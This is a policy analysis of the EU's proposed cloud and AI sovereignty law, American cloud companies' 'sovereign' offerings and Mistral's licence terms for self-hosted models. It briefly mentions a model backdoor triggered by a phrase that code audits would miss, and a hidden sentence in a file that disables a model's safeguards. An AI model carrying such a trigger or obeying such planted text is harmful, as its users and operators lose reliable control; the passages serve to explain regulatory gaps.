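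Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* says that the two lower levels stay open to the big American cloud companies. It also reports that Virkkunen conceded US firms would find the highest levels very difficult to reach while the CLOUD Act remains in force. But the CLOUD Act is also a problem at level 2, where a foreign-controlled provider has to show that it prevents foreign access to customers' data. The Commission writes in the proposal's preamble that the sovereign versions cloud companies now sell don't solve the problems of foreign legal reach and possible disruption. If auditors apply Annex III strictly, American-owned services will struggle at level 2 unless their owners give up most of their control. If auditors accept contracts and promises, the services will pass, but an American order could still stop them.

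The Act's ownership test is also less predictable than France's. SecNumCloud caps a single foreign shareholder at 24%. Under the Act, the test is whether a foreign company can exercise decisive influence, and auditors are to consider votes, vetoes, loans and very long supply agreements as well as shares. Google's stake in S3NS would not decide the result by itself, but an auditor might ask whether the stake and the software supply together give Google control. According to a note in Annex III, joint ventures with foreign companies can qualify for "this level", which appears to mean level 3.

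A provider that obeyed an American order anyway could lose its recognition and face national fines, and its customers could claim compensation. These penalties might make a subsidiary more willing to resist, but they wouldn't apply to an American software supplier that wasn't the cloud provider.

### Does a hosted model count as a cloud service?

Recital 10, a passage in the preamble that explains how to read the law, says that on-demand access to a remotely hosted AI system is a cloud service. A ministry that buys hosted access to a chatbot would therefore need a provider at the right level. The recital does not count the AI system itself or its underlying model as a cloud service.

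Although the definition excludes the model itself, point 2.1(g) would still cover the interruption if an American parent made its European subsidiary withdraw a model. The ministry would lose access to the model, and the recital includes access. It is harder to tell whether the separate rules on software, such as source code audits and level 4's ban on foreign control, apply to the model.

For those rules, the Act takes its definition of software from the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, which defines it as the part of an electronic information system that consists of computer code. Weights are numbers that a program reads, not instructions in a programming language, so a narrow reading would treat them as data. Article 37 of the proposal supports this reading a little, because it lists software and AI systems separately among the things the Commission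 may buy.

The argument for a broad reading is that developers distribute and install weights much like programs, and that weights largely determine what the finished system does. Annex III also calls for documents giving a model's name, version and training sources. But their purpose is to check that nobody misuses customers' data, so the requirement doesn't prove that the drafters regarded the model as a software component.

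Whether the weights count as data may not matter much for an ordinary remote stop. Licence checks, update tools and the programs that request decryption keys are all code, so the rules would apply to them either way. The question matters more in two other cases.

The first is a hidden fault in the weights. A developer could train a model to give bad answers when a prompt contains a particular phrase. A source code audit would not find this, because the behaviour isn't written anywhere that an auditor can read. If weights don't count as software under the law, the provider might not have to check for such a fault.

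The effect of level 4 also depends on whether weights count as software or data. If they are software, a defence ministry could not use an American company's proprietary model in a level 4 service, because the company decides how the model changes and which flaws to fix. If they are data, the ministry could run that model on an otherwise fully European cloud, but it would depend on the American company for every new version.

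If the ministry buys a licence and runs the model's weights on its own machines, it is probably buying software or an AI system rather than a cloud service, so the assurance levels would not apply. The American developer could then include the nightly licence check that a level 2 cloud provider would have to block. A contractor that runs a shared pool of machines for several ministries might count as a cloud provider, in which case the assurance levels would apply.

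### Would a safety stop count as disruption?

In the earlier interior ministry example, the model's American developer discovers on Monday that a sentence hidden in a file can switch off the model's safeguards. Suppose the model runs on a level 2 cloud and the developer wants to stop it that day.

If a European company owns the cloud, the developer can't use a remote switch because the provider must block it. The developer can still warn the provider, which can stop the model itself, since the Act does not forbid a provider from acting on a foreign company's advice.

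If an American company controls the cloud, the provider has less freedom. Point 2.1(g) requires the provider to prevent any foreign company from interrupting the service. There is no exception for safety, and the exception for "legitimate" measures covers only sanctions and similar measures. Under Annex III, the provider is also expected to refuse requests to interrupt the service and to be unable to grant them. Read literally, these rules would require the provider to refuse the American developer's request to withdraw a dangerous model, even if the provider's own engineers agreed that the model was dangerous.

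A sensible auditor would probably distinguish between a provider obeying the developer's instruction and making its own decision. The developer could send the provider evidence of the flaw without asking for anything, and the provider, as a company established in the EU, could then decide to stop the model. But lawyers might delay an urgent decision while they worked out whether a warning counted as a request.

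A repair could raise the same problem, because Annex II also mentions the quality of the service. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 blocked more harmless programming requests than the old one. A customer could call this a degradation of the service by a foreign company. The provider would be safer if it tested the classifier and chose to install it, as it would with any other update.

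The clause would not cover an order from a European regulator, because it concerns disruption by foreign states and companies. The AI Act has its own rules on withdrawing models. Parliament and the Council could remove most of the uncertainty by letting providers act on a foreign developer's safety warning if they check it themselves and inform the customer.

### Exceptions for buyers and for countries

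Article 30(4) lets a public body avoid the required level "on an exceptional basis" in any of three cases:

- no listed service can supply what it needs, and no reasonable alternative exists;
- it ran a similar tender within the past year and received no suitable bids;
- compliance would mean paying a disproportionate price.

The first case could matter a lot for AI, because a ministry might argue that no comparable service existed if the most capable models were available only on American clouds that had failed the audit. The ministry could not create this situation by writing its tender around one product, but it could point to real differences between models. Once it used the exception, none of the rules on remote stops would bind the supplier. Article 30 sets no time limit on the exception and requires no minister's approval, whereas the French decree limits each exemption to a year or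 18 months.

The other exception concerns foreign ownership at level 3 and is in Article 18 of the proposal. The annexes wrongly cite it as Article 19, which covers self-assessment for level 1.

Under Article 18, the Commission could approve a country, which would allow that country's companies to apply for level 3. The EU must have decided that the country protects personal data adequately, and the country must keep its cloud market open to European companies and give them equal access to public contracts. Its powers over data must not conflict with EU rules on lawful access. It also must not have measures in place to make a provider disrupt its service, apply sanctions that European law does not accept, or withhold state-of-the-art technology.

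The United States would fail several of these conditions under its current law. The order of June 2026 withheld state-of-the-art technology from foreigners, and the CLOUD Act applies to data in Europe. The conditions concern the powers a country has, whether or not it uses them, so a White House promise of restraint would not be enough. A strict reading might also exclude friendly countries such as Britain and Japan, which have their own sanctions and export control laws. The Commission may intend a more generous test, since it discussed its plans with both countries before publishing the proposal, and the preamble has the looser phrase "specific safeguards".

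Even after an approval, a foreign-controlled provider would have to pass the checks against disruption that apply at level 2. The Commission would have to suspend, change or repeal the approval if the country stopped meeting the conditions. Level 4 would allow no exception for foreign control.

### Chips stay outside the rules

Annex II excludes hardware, so a cloud could reach level 4 while running entirely on American processors. This is probably unavoidable at present, since a ban on American chips would leave very few machines that could run a large model. Article 32 only mildly encourages the use of European hardware, by giving it some weight in tenders for innovative cloud services and AI systems. The preamble suggests limiting all such European criteria to a combined 15 points out of 120.

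The line between software and excluded hardware is blurry because chips depend on code. Firmware is code, and under Annex III auditors check changes to it. The same reasoning could apply to the programs that verify an enclave before it receives a decryption key. If an American chip company revoked a certificate and a protected model could no longer restart, the cause would be a software check on excluded hardware. The Act wouldn't help a provider if the chip company stopped selling replacements.

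### Where the proposal stands

Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must agree on a text before the European Commission's proposal can become law. The proposal was still in progress, according to a briefing that Parliament's research service updated on 18 November 2026. Several European organisations supported it, while others, mostly from outside the EU, considered it discriminatory. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) expects the assurance levels to be one of the main points of conflict between Parliament and the Council.

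Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026) reported on 11 November that Parliament was presenting a report on reducing the EU's dependence on foreign cloud and AI services. MEPs want more control over essential technologies and help for European companies to compete abroad, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). In *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'*, Cattan (2026) welcomes the report as a challenge to the Commission's "AI first" approach and enthusiasm for data centres.

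Outside Parliament, critics disagree about whether the levels are too strict. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms companies, supports common criteria but wants them to be "ambitious but proportionate". In Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion think the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help public buyers build up open European technology, and they list the public-order threshold among its main problems. Their view gets some support from the Commission's own estimate that about 70% of contracts would stay at the level with no protection against disruption.

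Even if the EU agreed on the law quickly, it would take years to affect ministries' computers. If the law entered into force at the end of 2027, governments would have until the end of 2028 to complete their assessments, and a ministry that then had to switch providers could stay with its old one until the end of 2029.

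## What do US companies offer European buyers, and would it survive a US order?

The EU's cloud law is still years from taking effect, so a ministry or bank that wants protection now has to choose among products already on sale. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell sovereign clouds in Europe. They run some themselves, let European companies run others, and install some in the customer's own building with no outside connection. A US sanctions order would bind all three companies whatever they had promised. The services a customer could still use afterwards would depend on who runs the machines, who holds the model's weights, and how long the machines and the model can run without repairs.

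### Microsoft's pledge

In April 2025 Microsoft said it would fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. If a court still required it to stop, European partners would keep services going. Microsoft would store back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and give these partners the legal right to use it. It also said a board made up entirely of European nationals would oversee its European data centres.

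A year later, Microsoft executives Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026) reported in *One year on* that the board was in place and that contracts now included the pledge to go to court. They did not mention the Swiss repository.

The pledge covers fewer customers than the publicity might suggest. Microsoft added it to its standard data protection terms in September 2025, for the European Commission and for national, federal and regional governments in the EU and several other European countries. It does not extend to banks and other private companies, or to international organisations, so it would not cover the International Criminal Court.

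The promise about code also applies only if a court requires Microsoft to suspend services. Government departments issue sanctions and export controls, and these can take effect immediately, as Anthropic's order did. Read literally, the promise would give partners no right to the code until Microsoft had sued and lost. In the meantime, Microsoft would have to obey the order unless a judge suspended it.

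Microsoft has also announced a control called Data Guardian. When its engineers remotely access European systems that hold customers' data, staff who live in Europe must approve and monitor the access, and a tamper-evident log records it. This would make a secret intervention harder but would do less against an open order, since Microsoft could tell those staff to approve what the law required.

### Microsoft's technology under European operators

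Eligible customers who want more distance from Microsoft can use a cloud that a European company runs on Microsoft's technology. France has Bleu, owned entirely by the consultancy Capgemini and the telecoms company Orange. In March, the German software company SAP (2026) reported that Bleu was still seeking the SecNumCloud certificate. In Germany, SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud provides a similar service for public administration. The German IT company Arvato Systems handles Delos's daily operations, and Microsoft supplies software that the German cybersecurity agency tests and approves.

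Both clouds are separate from Microsoft's global network, so an American employee should not be able to close a ministry's account there, but both clouds still need Microsoft's updates.

In November 2025, Delos Cloud (2025) announced an agreement with Microsoft to keep services running if sanctions restricted Microsoft's cloud in Europe. Delos could then use Microsoft's code to serve affected customers on systems that SAP manages, according to Techzine's *SAP strengthens European digital resilience with cloud alliances*. Accounts differ on who would benefit. Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025) describes a promise to Delos's government clients. Arvato Systems' *National Cloud Providers Announce Increased Cooperation* (2025) describes a fallback that other public bodies and regulated industries could also use. Delos's clients would already be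 on the platform when a US order came, but these other organizations would have to move there during the crisis.

Arvato, which would help run Delos, the fallback cloud, calls the agreement "a theoretical safeguard". It warns that moving a government's systems would be complex and slow, and that Delos offers only some of Microsoft's services. A full move would probably fail if the old systems did not stay available long enough. Arvato thinks Delos makes more sense for customers who leave Microsoft's public cloud in advance. It has a commercial interest in encouraging such moves, but its practical objections are convincing.

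### Amazon's separate cloud

Amazon itself runs the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026 and is physically and logically separate from Amazon's other cloud regions. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says that only EU residents operate it and that it does not critically depend on infrastructure outside the EU (AWS 2026). Chavez adds that Amazon plans to gradually restrict the cloud's staff to EU citizens. The systems for logins, billing and measuring usage are also in the EU.

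Amazon says this cloud could run "indefinitely" if its communications with the rest of the world failed. In exceptional cases, authorised employees living in the EU could use a replica of the source code to maintain it. These measures help protect against a remote stop from Seattle, but Amazon is describing a break in communications rather than a legal order, and the people who would keep the cloud running work for companies that Amazon owns.

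Amazon set up a new European parent company and three German subsidiaries, whose managers are EU citizens with a duty to act in the sovereign cloud's best interest. That duty may not decide the outcome if the managers and Amazon disagree, because the owner of a German limited company can normally give its managers binding instructions and dismiss them. The advisory board would not be much of a check on Amazon either, since it can only advise and three of its five members are Amazon employees.

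German officials have been more favourable to this model than French officials. Claudia Plattner, president of the German cybersecurity agency, said in Amazon's launch announcement that the future of the big American cloud companies in Europe lay in such separately operated services. She also said her agency would closely monitor how Amazon implemented the promised controls.

### Google's range and the disconnected systems

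Google offers software controls on its own cloud, clouds that local partners run (S3NS in France), and a fully air-gapped system. Customers could keep using the air-gapped system if Google stopped serving them.

Microsoft began selling something similar in February 2026. It says customers can run its infrastructure software on their own premises with no cloud connection, along with server programs for email, shared documents, calls and chat. A third product, Foundry Local, runs AI models on the customer's machines. Channel Dive reports that only "qualified customers" can use it to run large models on fully disconnected systems.

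These products offer the most protection against a sudden cutoff because the supplier has no connection for sending a stop signal. The customer still has to check whether the licence expires and employ people who can run the system.

### Which AI models come with these clouds?

A well-protected cloud may not offer the model a buyer wants. Developers decide where to offer their models, and they often provide the most capable ones as hosted services without releasing the weights.

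Amazon's sovereign cloud includes Bedrock, its service for using AI models. In May 2026 Amazon announced additions for the following months. *AWS Sovereign Cloud*, by Fröhlich and Söldner, lists them as Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's proprietary models were not among them. By then, Amazon's cloud regions for US government customers already offered Kiro, a programming tool that runs on Claude.

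Amazon could withdraw any of these models from its service. A ministry with its own copy of an open-weight model could then run it elsewhere, but it could not run Nova elsewhere unless Amazon gave it the weights.

Amazon also announced Mantle, a new system for running models on Bedrock, and promised that Amazon's operators would never be able to see customers' requests or the models' answers. This reduces the data that staff could give an investigator, but it also makes misuse harder for them to spot.

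In September 2025, OpenAI and SAP announced "OpenAI for Germany", which would give German officials access to OpenAI's proprietary models through Delos (OpenAI, 2025). They planned to launch it in 2026, with 4,000 AI chips in Germany. They promised strict data sovereignty but did not explain who would hold the weights and keys, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could withdraw a model without Delos's cooperation.

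The Decoder's *SAP and OpenAI plan to launch an AI platform* questions the project's sovereignty because it uses Microsoft's Azure technology and American companies must obey the CLOUD Act. The CLOUD Act risk is probably smaller than the article suggests if Microsoft supplies only software and cannot access Delos's data. Whether OpenAI can access requests matters more, and this is unclear from the announcement.

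Gemini is the clearest option for a site with no outside connection, because customers can buy it on an air-gapped server. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel advertise a catalogue of more than 11,000 open and commercial models for Microsoft's sovereign clouds. Buyers can't tell from that number whether a particular leading model will run offline, so they have to ask about it by name.

| Offer | Who runs it | How updates arrive | If the US company stops helping | Who could withdraw a model |
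|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's public cloud in Europe | Microsoft | Microsoft installs them | Partners may use stored code if a court stops Microsoft | Microsoft; developer by contract or key |
| Bleu and Delos | French and German companies | Microsoft supplies them to the operator | Service continues without new fixes; Delos has rights to Microsoft's code | Operator; developer if it hosts the model or kept a key |
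| Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon's EU staff | Amazon supplies and installs them | Amazon says it can run "indefinitely" if isolated | Amazon |
| S3NS, with Google's technology | S3NS | Google sends them; S3NS tests and installs them | Service continues, but without new fixes | S3NS; developer only through a key or licence |
| Microsoft's or Google's disconnected systems | Customer or its contractor | Someone brings them in | System continues until a licence expires or it becomes unsafe | Customer; supplier only through a built-in expiry |

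### Why an American parent cannot promise immunity

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. The inquiry's rapporteur, Dany Wattebled, asked whether Carniaux could guarantee that Microsoft would never give French citizens' data to the US government without the French authorities' explicit agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but that such a transfer had never happened.

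Microsoft's critics often quote Carniaux's answer, though it revealed nothing new about the law. A company that must obey valid American orders cannot honestly guarantee that it will refuse them. He was asked about data, so his testimony is weaker evidence about a cutoff. It also concerned data that customers entrust to Microsoft, and an operator such as Bleu could answer differently if Microsoft has no access to its systems.

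Microsoft is more optimistic about its own legal protection. It wrote in 2025 that the 2018 CLOUD Act guarantees its right to object to US demands that conflict with EU law. But without an EU-US data-sharing agreement, Microsoft could not use the Act's own procedure for most EU customers. It would have to rely on comity, the doctrine under which US courts weigh conflicts with foreign law.

Microsoft has even less room to resist a sanctions order. It can promise to compensate a customer and may decide that a lawsuit is worth the expense, but it cannot violate a criminal prohibition and treat the penalty as a business cost. Its promise to sue therefore helps only if a judge blocks the order before the customer's work stops.

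### What could a European subsidiary or partner do?

US sanctions generally bind American citizens, wherever they live, and companies organised under American law. Under most sanctions programmes, a subsidiary incorporated in Germany is neither. It might therefore keep serving a sanctioned ministry without breaking the sanctions itself, as long as no American approved the decision, repaired the software or otherwise helped. A subsidiary that depends on its parent's engineers could not do this for long, and the parent might order it to stop rather than risk being accused of evasion.

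Export controls go further because American software can remain subject to them after it has left the United States. A German company might therefore break US law by supplying that software to a customer the order excludes. The EU's blocking statute could give a subsidiary a legal reason to refuse its parent, but it would not protect the parent in the United States.

An independent partner such as Delos is in a better position, especially if it already has the software and an unconditional right to use it. It then needs nothing further from Microsoft. If Microsoft has to approve the transfer or unlock the files after the order arrives, that help may be illegal.

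Code escrow is the usual way to avoid this problem. The supplier deposits its code with an independent holder, who must release it when an agreed event occurs. Microsoft's Swiss repository may not be escrow in this sense, because Microsoft wrote that "we" would store the code copies and named no independent holder. If Microsoft controls the repository, partners may need its permission to access the code after a US order.

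Even an independent Swiss holder might give way to US pressure. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed barring American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank. The Treasury never finalised the measure, but Chavez reports that MBaer went into liquidation the day after the proposal. MBaer had already been appealing against a Swiss decision to revoke its licence, and it dropped the appeal when it faced losing access to dollars. A software trustee with American customers or banks could face a similar threat, as could SAP, which does a great deal of business in the United States.

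### What is stored code worth?

The Stack's *Rattled Microsoft promises EU cloud contingency plans* notes that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, did not specify which code the company would store. To turn source code, the text that programmers write, into a working cloud, a partner also needs the tools that build the programs, the settings for thousands of machines, and the keys used to verify that updates are genuine. It also needs data centres, and a right to copy Microsoft's software does not include a right to take over the more than 200 that Microsoft expects to have in Europe by 2027.

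Suppose that Washington sanctions a German ministry that uses Microsoft's public cloud, and that Delos is allowed to use the code. Delos would still have to find server capacity for the ministry's systems, copy its files and rebuild any application that relies on a service Delos lacks. Microsoft normally lets customers export their data at any time, but the ministry could not export data from a suspended account. The move might be possible if the US government allowed six months to wind down, as it did for the International Criminal Court, but an order like the one Anthropic received on a Friday afternoon would allow no time.

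After the move, Delos would have to maintain Microsoft's software without Microsoft's engineers, much as S3NS would have to manage without Google's. Arvato points out that much of a cloud's security also depends on automatically exchanging information about attacks, so that a new kind of attack detected abroad can be recognised in Europe. An isolated cloud would lose those warnings. Delos and Bleu have agreed to help each other in a crisis, and sharing what they detect would replace some of them.

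For an AI service, the weights matter more than most of the code. Microsoft's promise mentions code but not weights, and Microsoft could not give away another developer's model without that developer's permission.

If a partner did have readable weights, it could keep an AI service going much more easily than a whole cloud. The weights don't have to be compiled, and open-source software can run many models. A small team with enough chips might restore a document-summarising service within days. The model would gradually fall behind newer ones but still be useful.

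A European buyer could ask the developer to deposit a model's encrypted weights with an independent holder, along with the keys and a tested program for running the model. Developers have good reasons to refuse, because each extra copy is another target for thieves and they could not recall the model once the holder released the keys. Developers might agree for older or less dangerous models, which would be enough for many ministries.

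### "Sovereignty washing"

European critics call it "sovereignty washing" when a service is sold as sovereign but a foreign company still controls it. The US companies' own marketing provides some evidence of this. Amazon describes its ordinary global cloud as "sovereign-by-design" and says most customers can meet their needs in its existing EU regions. Microsoft likewise believes its public cloud meets most customers' sovereignty requirements, and it offers Bleu and Delos only to certain eligible customers. Most buyers would therefore get the versions that protect them least against a cutoff.

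The Next Web's *Europe’s cloud dependency is a political risk, not just a technical one* argues that American companies' sovereign products address where data is located but cannot change who controls the company or which laws it must obey. This objection is fair for Microsoft's public cloud and Amazon's subsidiaries, but less convincing for S3NS, which Thales controls. The European Commission evidently sees value in that arrangement. In April 2026 it awarded its €180 million cloud tender to four European companies, and one of the contracts relies on S3NS.

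Cleura, a European cloud company that competes with Microsoft, is harsher in its *Analysis of Microsoft's new "European digital commitments"*. It says Microsoft's professed respect for European law isn't credible because the company has repeatedly broken competition and privacy rules. It also notes that Smith told Congress in 2024 that Microsoft does not comply with a Chinese law requiring companies to help the intelligence services. That gives Europeans little reassurance, because a company can threaten to leave a foreign market but would find it much harder to defy its home government.

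The best defence of these products is more modest than their advertising. Chavez concedes that none can stop a cutoff, but argues they can slow it, make it harder to hide and give a partner grounds to challenge it.

These offers do slow a cutoff when a European operator or the customer runs the servers. A ministry that can keep working for several weeks has time to move its files, negotiate or find another model. On Microsoft's public cloud, the same ministry might not have that time, even with a European board overseeing the service.

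It is harder to guarantee that a cutoff would come to light. According to Chavez, Microsoft corrected its testimony about the prosecutor's email after reports that the company had told the International Criminal Court to disconnect him or lose the whole service. If those reports are accurate, a supplier can cause a cutoff without touching the account. An access log would show only that the customer had disconnected its own employee. Microsoft's pledge to contest an order to stop serving a government might not apply either, because the government would formally still have its service.

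A legal challenge could help if the order were badly drafted or the government lacked the authority it claimed. It would help less in a dispute over an AI model's safety, because a judge might hesitate to suspend an order that officials said was preventing cyberattacks. Anthropic's customers got Fable 5 back because the company satisfied the Commerce Department, which a European partner with a copy of the source code could not have done.

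## What control does a European developer keep over a model on a customer's machines?

A ministry that doesn't trust American suppliers' promises can license a model from a European developer and run it on its own machines. US sanctions would not directly bind a French developer, and the developer could not switch off a readable copy on the ministry's machines. The French developer Mistral sells models this way. Its contracts still let it suspend a customer, withdraw a model or demand that the customer delete its copy, but it usually needs the customer's help to enforce these terms.

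### How Mistral sells independence

凤凰网科技's *美管制Anthropic正中对手下怀 “欧洲版OpenAI”：不该依赖美国模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, reports a speech that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave in London in June 2025, a year before the June 2026 cutoff. He said that customers need to be able to turn their AI systems on and off themselves and should not leave that power to another country.

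Mensch has since broadened the argument from governments to suppliers. The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers ‘immense leverage’* describes a post in which he urges companies to abandon models whose weights they can't hold. The article cites some support for his warning, including Anthropic's decision in 2025 to cut off Windsurf, a coding startup, while it was building a rival product. But Mensch offered no evidence for his claim that providers use customers' information to decide whom to compete with, and his advice favors Mistral's own products.

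In August 2026 Mistral AI (2026) wrote that most of its customers run its models "inside their own data centers and cloud environments". A bank that runs a model in its own data centre controls the machine, but a bank that runs it in the cloud may be renting space from Amazon or Microsoft, which can close the account. Mistral did not say how many customers are in each group.

In the same announcement, Mistral promoted computing capacity that it operates itself. It plans to build up to one gigawatt of capacity by 2030 and is asking large companies for multi-year commitments. Customers who move to this capacity get a French supplier, but Mistral can cut off their access, as any host can.

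The French armed forces are the best-known customer for the independent version. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces notified Mistral of a three-year framework agreement on 16 December 2025, which the ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees, according to the defence news site Army Recognition. AMIAD had already signed a preliminary agreement with Mistral in March 2025, according to the ministry. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reports that affiliated bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission can also use Mistral's models, software and services. Mistral said it would deploy them "on France's own infrastructure" and adapt models using defence data, according to Inside Telecom's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*.

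If the armed forces hold readable weights, they could keep using a model after a dispute with Mistral. A buyer this large can also negotiate its own contract, which may give it better rights than Mistral's standard terms.

### What the standard contract allows

Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), which took effect on 28 May 2026, apply to customers who get a Mistral model through a cloud company or a reseller, whether the model runs on the cloud company's machines or the customer's own. Mistral says in the terms that it has no access to those machines or to the customer's data, but it reserves several rights. The last column of the table assumes that the customer has readable weights on its own machines.

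| Mistral's right | Conditions | Does it work if the customer refuses? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend or end access | Breach, unpaid fees, a legal requirement, or use that could harm anyone | No, the customer has to stop the model |
| Discontinue a product | Six months' notice | Mistral can stop selling the product, but the copy keeps running |
| Require deletion | Within seven days of the contract's end, with a certificate from the customer | No |
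| Watermark the weights | Applies where customers have access to weights | Yes, because the mark is already in the copy |
| Audit the customer | Reseller sales only; once a year, with 30 business days' notice | No, the auditor needs access to the building and computers |

Of these five rights, only the watermark works fully without the customer's cooperation, and it cannot stop a model from running. If somebody published stolen weights, Mistral could use the watermark to trace them to the customer whose copy had leaked. Mistral could not use it to detect that a ministry was still running its copy after the licence had ended, and Mistral says the watermark gives the company no access to the copy.

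Mistral can also refuse to supply new versions, and it can sue. Under the contract, disputes with European customers go to the courts in Paris, where a judge could order a company to stop using the model and fine it for each day of delay. Most companies would probably stop before a judge ordered them to. But a lawsuit would be too slow for an urgent safety problem.

If the model runs on a cloud company's machines, the cloud company can suspend it without the customer's consent. Mistral has no access to these machines, so it would have to ask the cloud company to suspend the model.

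The discontinuation clause lets Mistral end a product's "availability", but it does not explicitly require customers to delete the copies they already have. They must delete them only when the contract itself ends. But Mistral does not promise to correct defects, so a customer who keeps an old model may have to repair it alone.

Mistral's right to suspend a customer is much broader. It can do so without notice if it thinks continued use could cause "risk or harm" to anyone, and the customer's only stated remedy is an appeal through the help centre. It can also do so to comply with the law. A French company has to obey EU sanctions, so an Indian refinery that switched from Microsoft to Mistral could lose its right to use the model, just as Nayara lost its email.

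The terms don't rule out a built-in expiry date. A ministry that wants sole control over when the model stops running should ask Mistral to confirm in writing that its copy has no such date. It could then check by running the copy on a disconnected machine with the clock set a few years ahead.

### Safeguards the customer can turn off

Mistral provides filters that check the output of some of its products, and its partner terms let customers turn them off. Customers who do so are solely responsible for what the model produces. Some may have good reason to, such as a police force that needs summaries of violent material a filter would block. But the same terms would also let a customer turn off a filter that Mistral had added to fix a safety flaw.

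The terms also forbid customers to bypass "moderation mechanisms" or carry out any "vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing". The ban on bypassing moderation is hard to reconcile with the permission to turn filters off. The ban on testing is a bigger problem for a ministry with a disconnected copy. The ministry has to watch for misuse itself but would need Mistral's permission to try to break the safeguards, so it would be sensible to negotiate an exception.

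It is also unclear which rules govern how customers may use the model. According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, from a site that archives companies' terms, Mistral's usage policy does not cover models that customers host themselves or get from partners. But the partner terms prohibit any use that violates Mistral's policies. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* relies on suspending or closing accounts and, where appropriate, reporting users to the authorities. Mistral can automatically monitor its own service for violations, but a copy on a disconnected server has no account that Mistral could suspend or close.

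Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) add duties for models with "systemic risk", the EU AI Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. Mistral may withdraw such a model if it reasonably decides that a risk has become unacceptable. It must try to provide an alternative and give reasonable notice, unless an authority requires it to act faster. Customers must help Mistral carry out safety measures when asked and report any serious incident to it within 48 hours of learning of it.

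The incident reports are supposed to give Mistral information it can't collect itself. They would help with accidents the customer notices, such as a model giving dangerous instructions to hospital staff, but would do little about deliberate misuse. An employee who uses the model to write attack code is unlikely to report it.

### Buying directly from Mistral

Companies that buy directly from Mistral accept a more intrusive contract than those that buy through a partner. The current direct terms for models on customers' own machines took effect on 25 March (Mistral AI, 2026). They let Mistral audit the customer on ten business days' notice. Mistral may use its own staff, and the audit can cover the whole agreement. Under the partner terms, the auditor must be an outside company with no competing interests and may check only whether the customer has respected its licence and made the required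 deletions. Under both sets of terms, Mistral can require the customer to destroy unauthorised copies.

If the price depends on the number of users, pages or machines, the customer must also send Mistral a count every quarter. After a suspected leak of the weights, the customer must tell Mistral immediately and, at its own expense, take any reasonable steps Mistral requests. Neither duty gives Mistral a remote connection. But an intelligence agency could hardly let a supplier's employees inspect computers that hold classified files, so it would need different terms.

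Customers' right to refuse changes to the contract also depends on which version applies. ConductAtlas reports that Mistral changed its general commercial terms on 25 September 2026. Previously, customers could object to a significant change in the terms and keep the old ones for up to a year. Now, customers who object generally have to stop using the product before the change takes effect. The March terms for customers' own machines still include the earlier right.

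The September terms also require customers to obey all applicable sanctions and export controls, including those of the United States. A ministry would not breach this clause just because the United States had sanctioned it, since sanctions mainly forbid others from dealing with the target. A European bank that kept serving the ministry might be at greater risk of breaching the clause, though it could argue that American law does not cover the transaction and so is not "applicable".

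### When the seller is American

Under Mistral's partner terms, a customer's licence to the French company's model ends automatically if the customer's contract with the partner ends. An American order that ends that contract can therefore end a European customer's licence, even if the order does not mention Mistral.

In July 2026 Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced that Microsoft would offer Mistral's models in several forms, from its ordinary cloud to systems that run fully disconnected. Suppose an interior ministry buys a disconnected system from Microsoft, with a Mistral model under the partner terms, and the US government then sanctions the ministry. Microsoft has to end the contract. This also ends the ministry's licence from Mistral, and the ministry has seven days to delete the model and any version it has adapted for its own work.

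The copy would still run, so the ministry could ignore the deadline or ask Mistral for a direct licence. Mistral might well agree, but the ministry would be negotiating in a crisis with a company that does a lot of business with Microsoft.

The same clause applies if Mistral's contract with the partner ends, for instance after a commercial dispute. All the customers the partner supplied under these terms would then lose their licences at once. The six months' notice for discontinued products would not clearly protect them, because Mistral would not have discontinued anything. A buyer could avoid the problem by contracting directly with Mistral, or by adding a sentence to the contract that keeps its licence in force if the partner drops out.

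### Mistral's other foreign ties

Mistral markets itself as French, but many of its investors are foreign. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in a round led by Samsung Electronics of South Korea. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* also lists American investors, including the venture firms a16z, General Catalyst and Lightspeed, the chip company Nvidia, Salesforce's investment arm and funds managed by BlackRock. The EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg also took part.

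Minority investors can't order Mistral to hand over files or cut off a customer, and their nationality does not make Mistral an American company. Large shareholders could still influence its decisions, especially if they had vetoes or seats on the board. The announcement does not give the size of each stake, so buyers can't tell whether Mistral would pass SecNumCloud's ownership test. This would matter if Mistral wanted the certificate for its own cloud, but much less for weights on a ministry's machines.

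Mistral also does business in the United States. Customers of its hosted service can choose to have their requests processed there, and Californian law governs partner contracts with American customers. An American court might therefore claim jurisdiction over Mistral, as the Canadian court did over OVHcloud. But if the model runs on a ministry's own computers, Mistral has almost nothing to hand over. The main exception is material that the ministry includes in a request for technical help.

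The dependence on Nvidia is harder to escape. Mistral trains and runs its models on Nvidia's chips, and most customers who host the models use Nvidia's chips too. If the US government stopped the supply, Mistral would have trouble training new models, and a ministry might not be able to replace a failed server.

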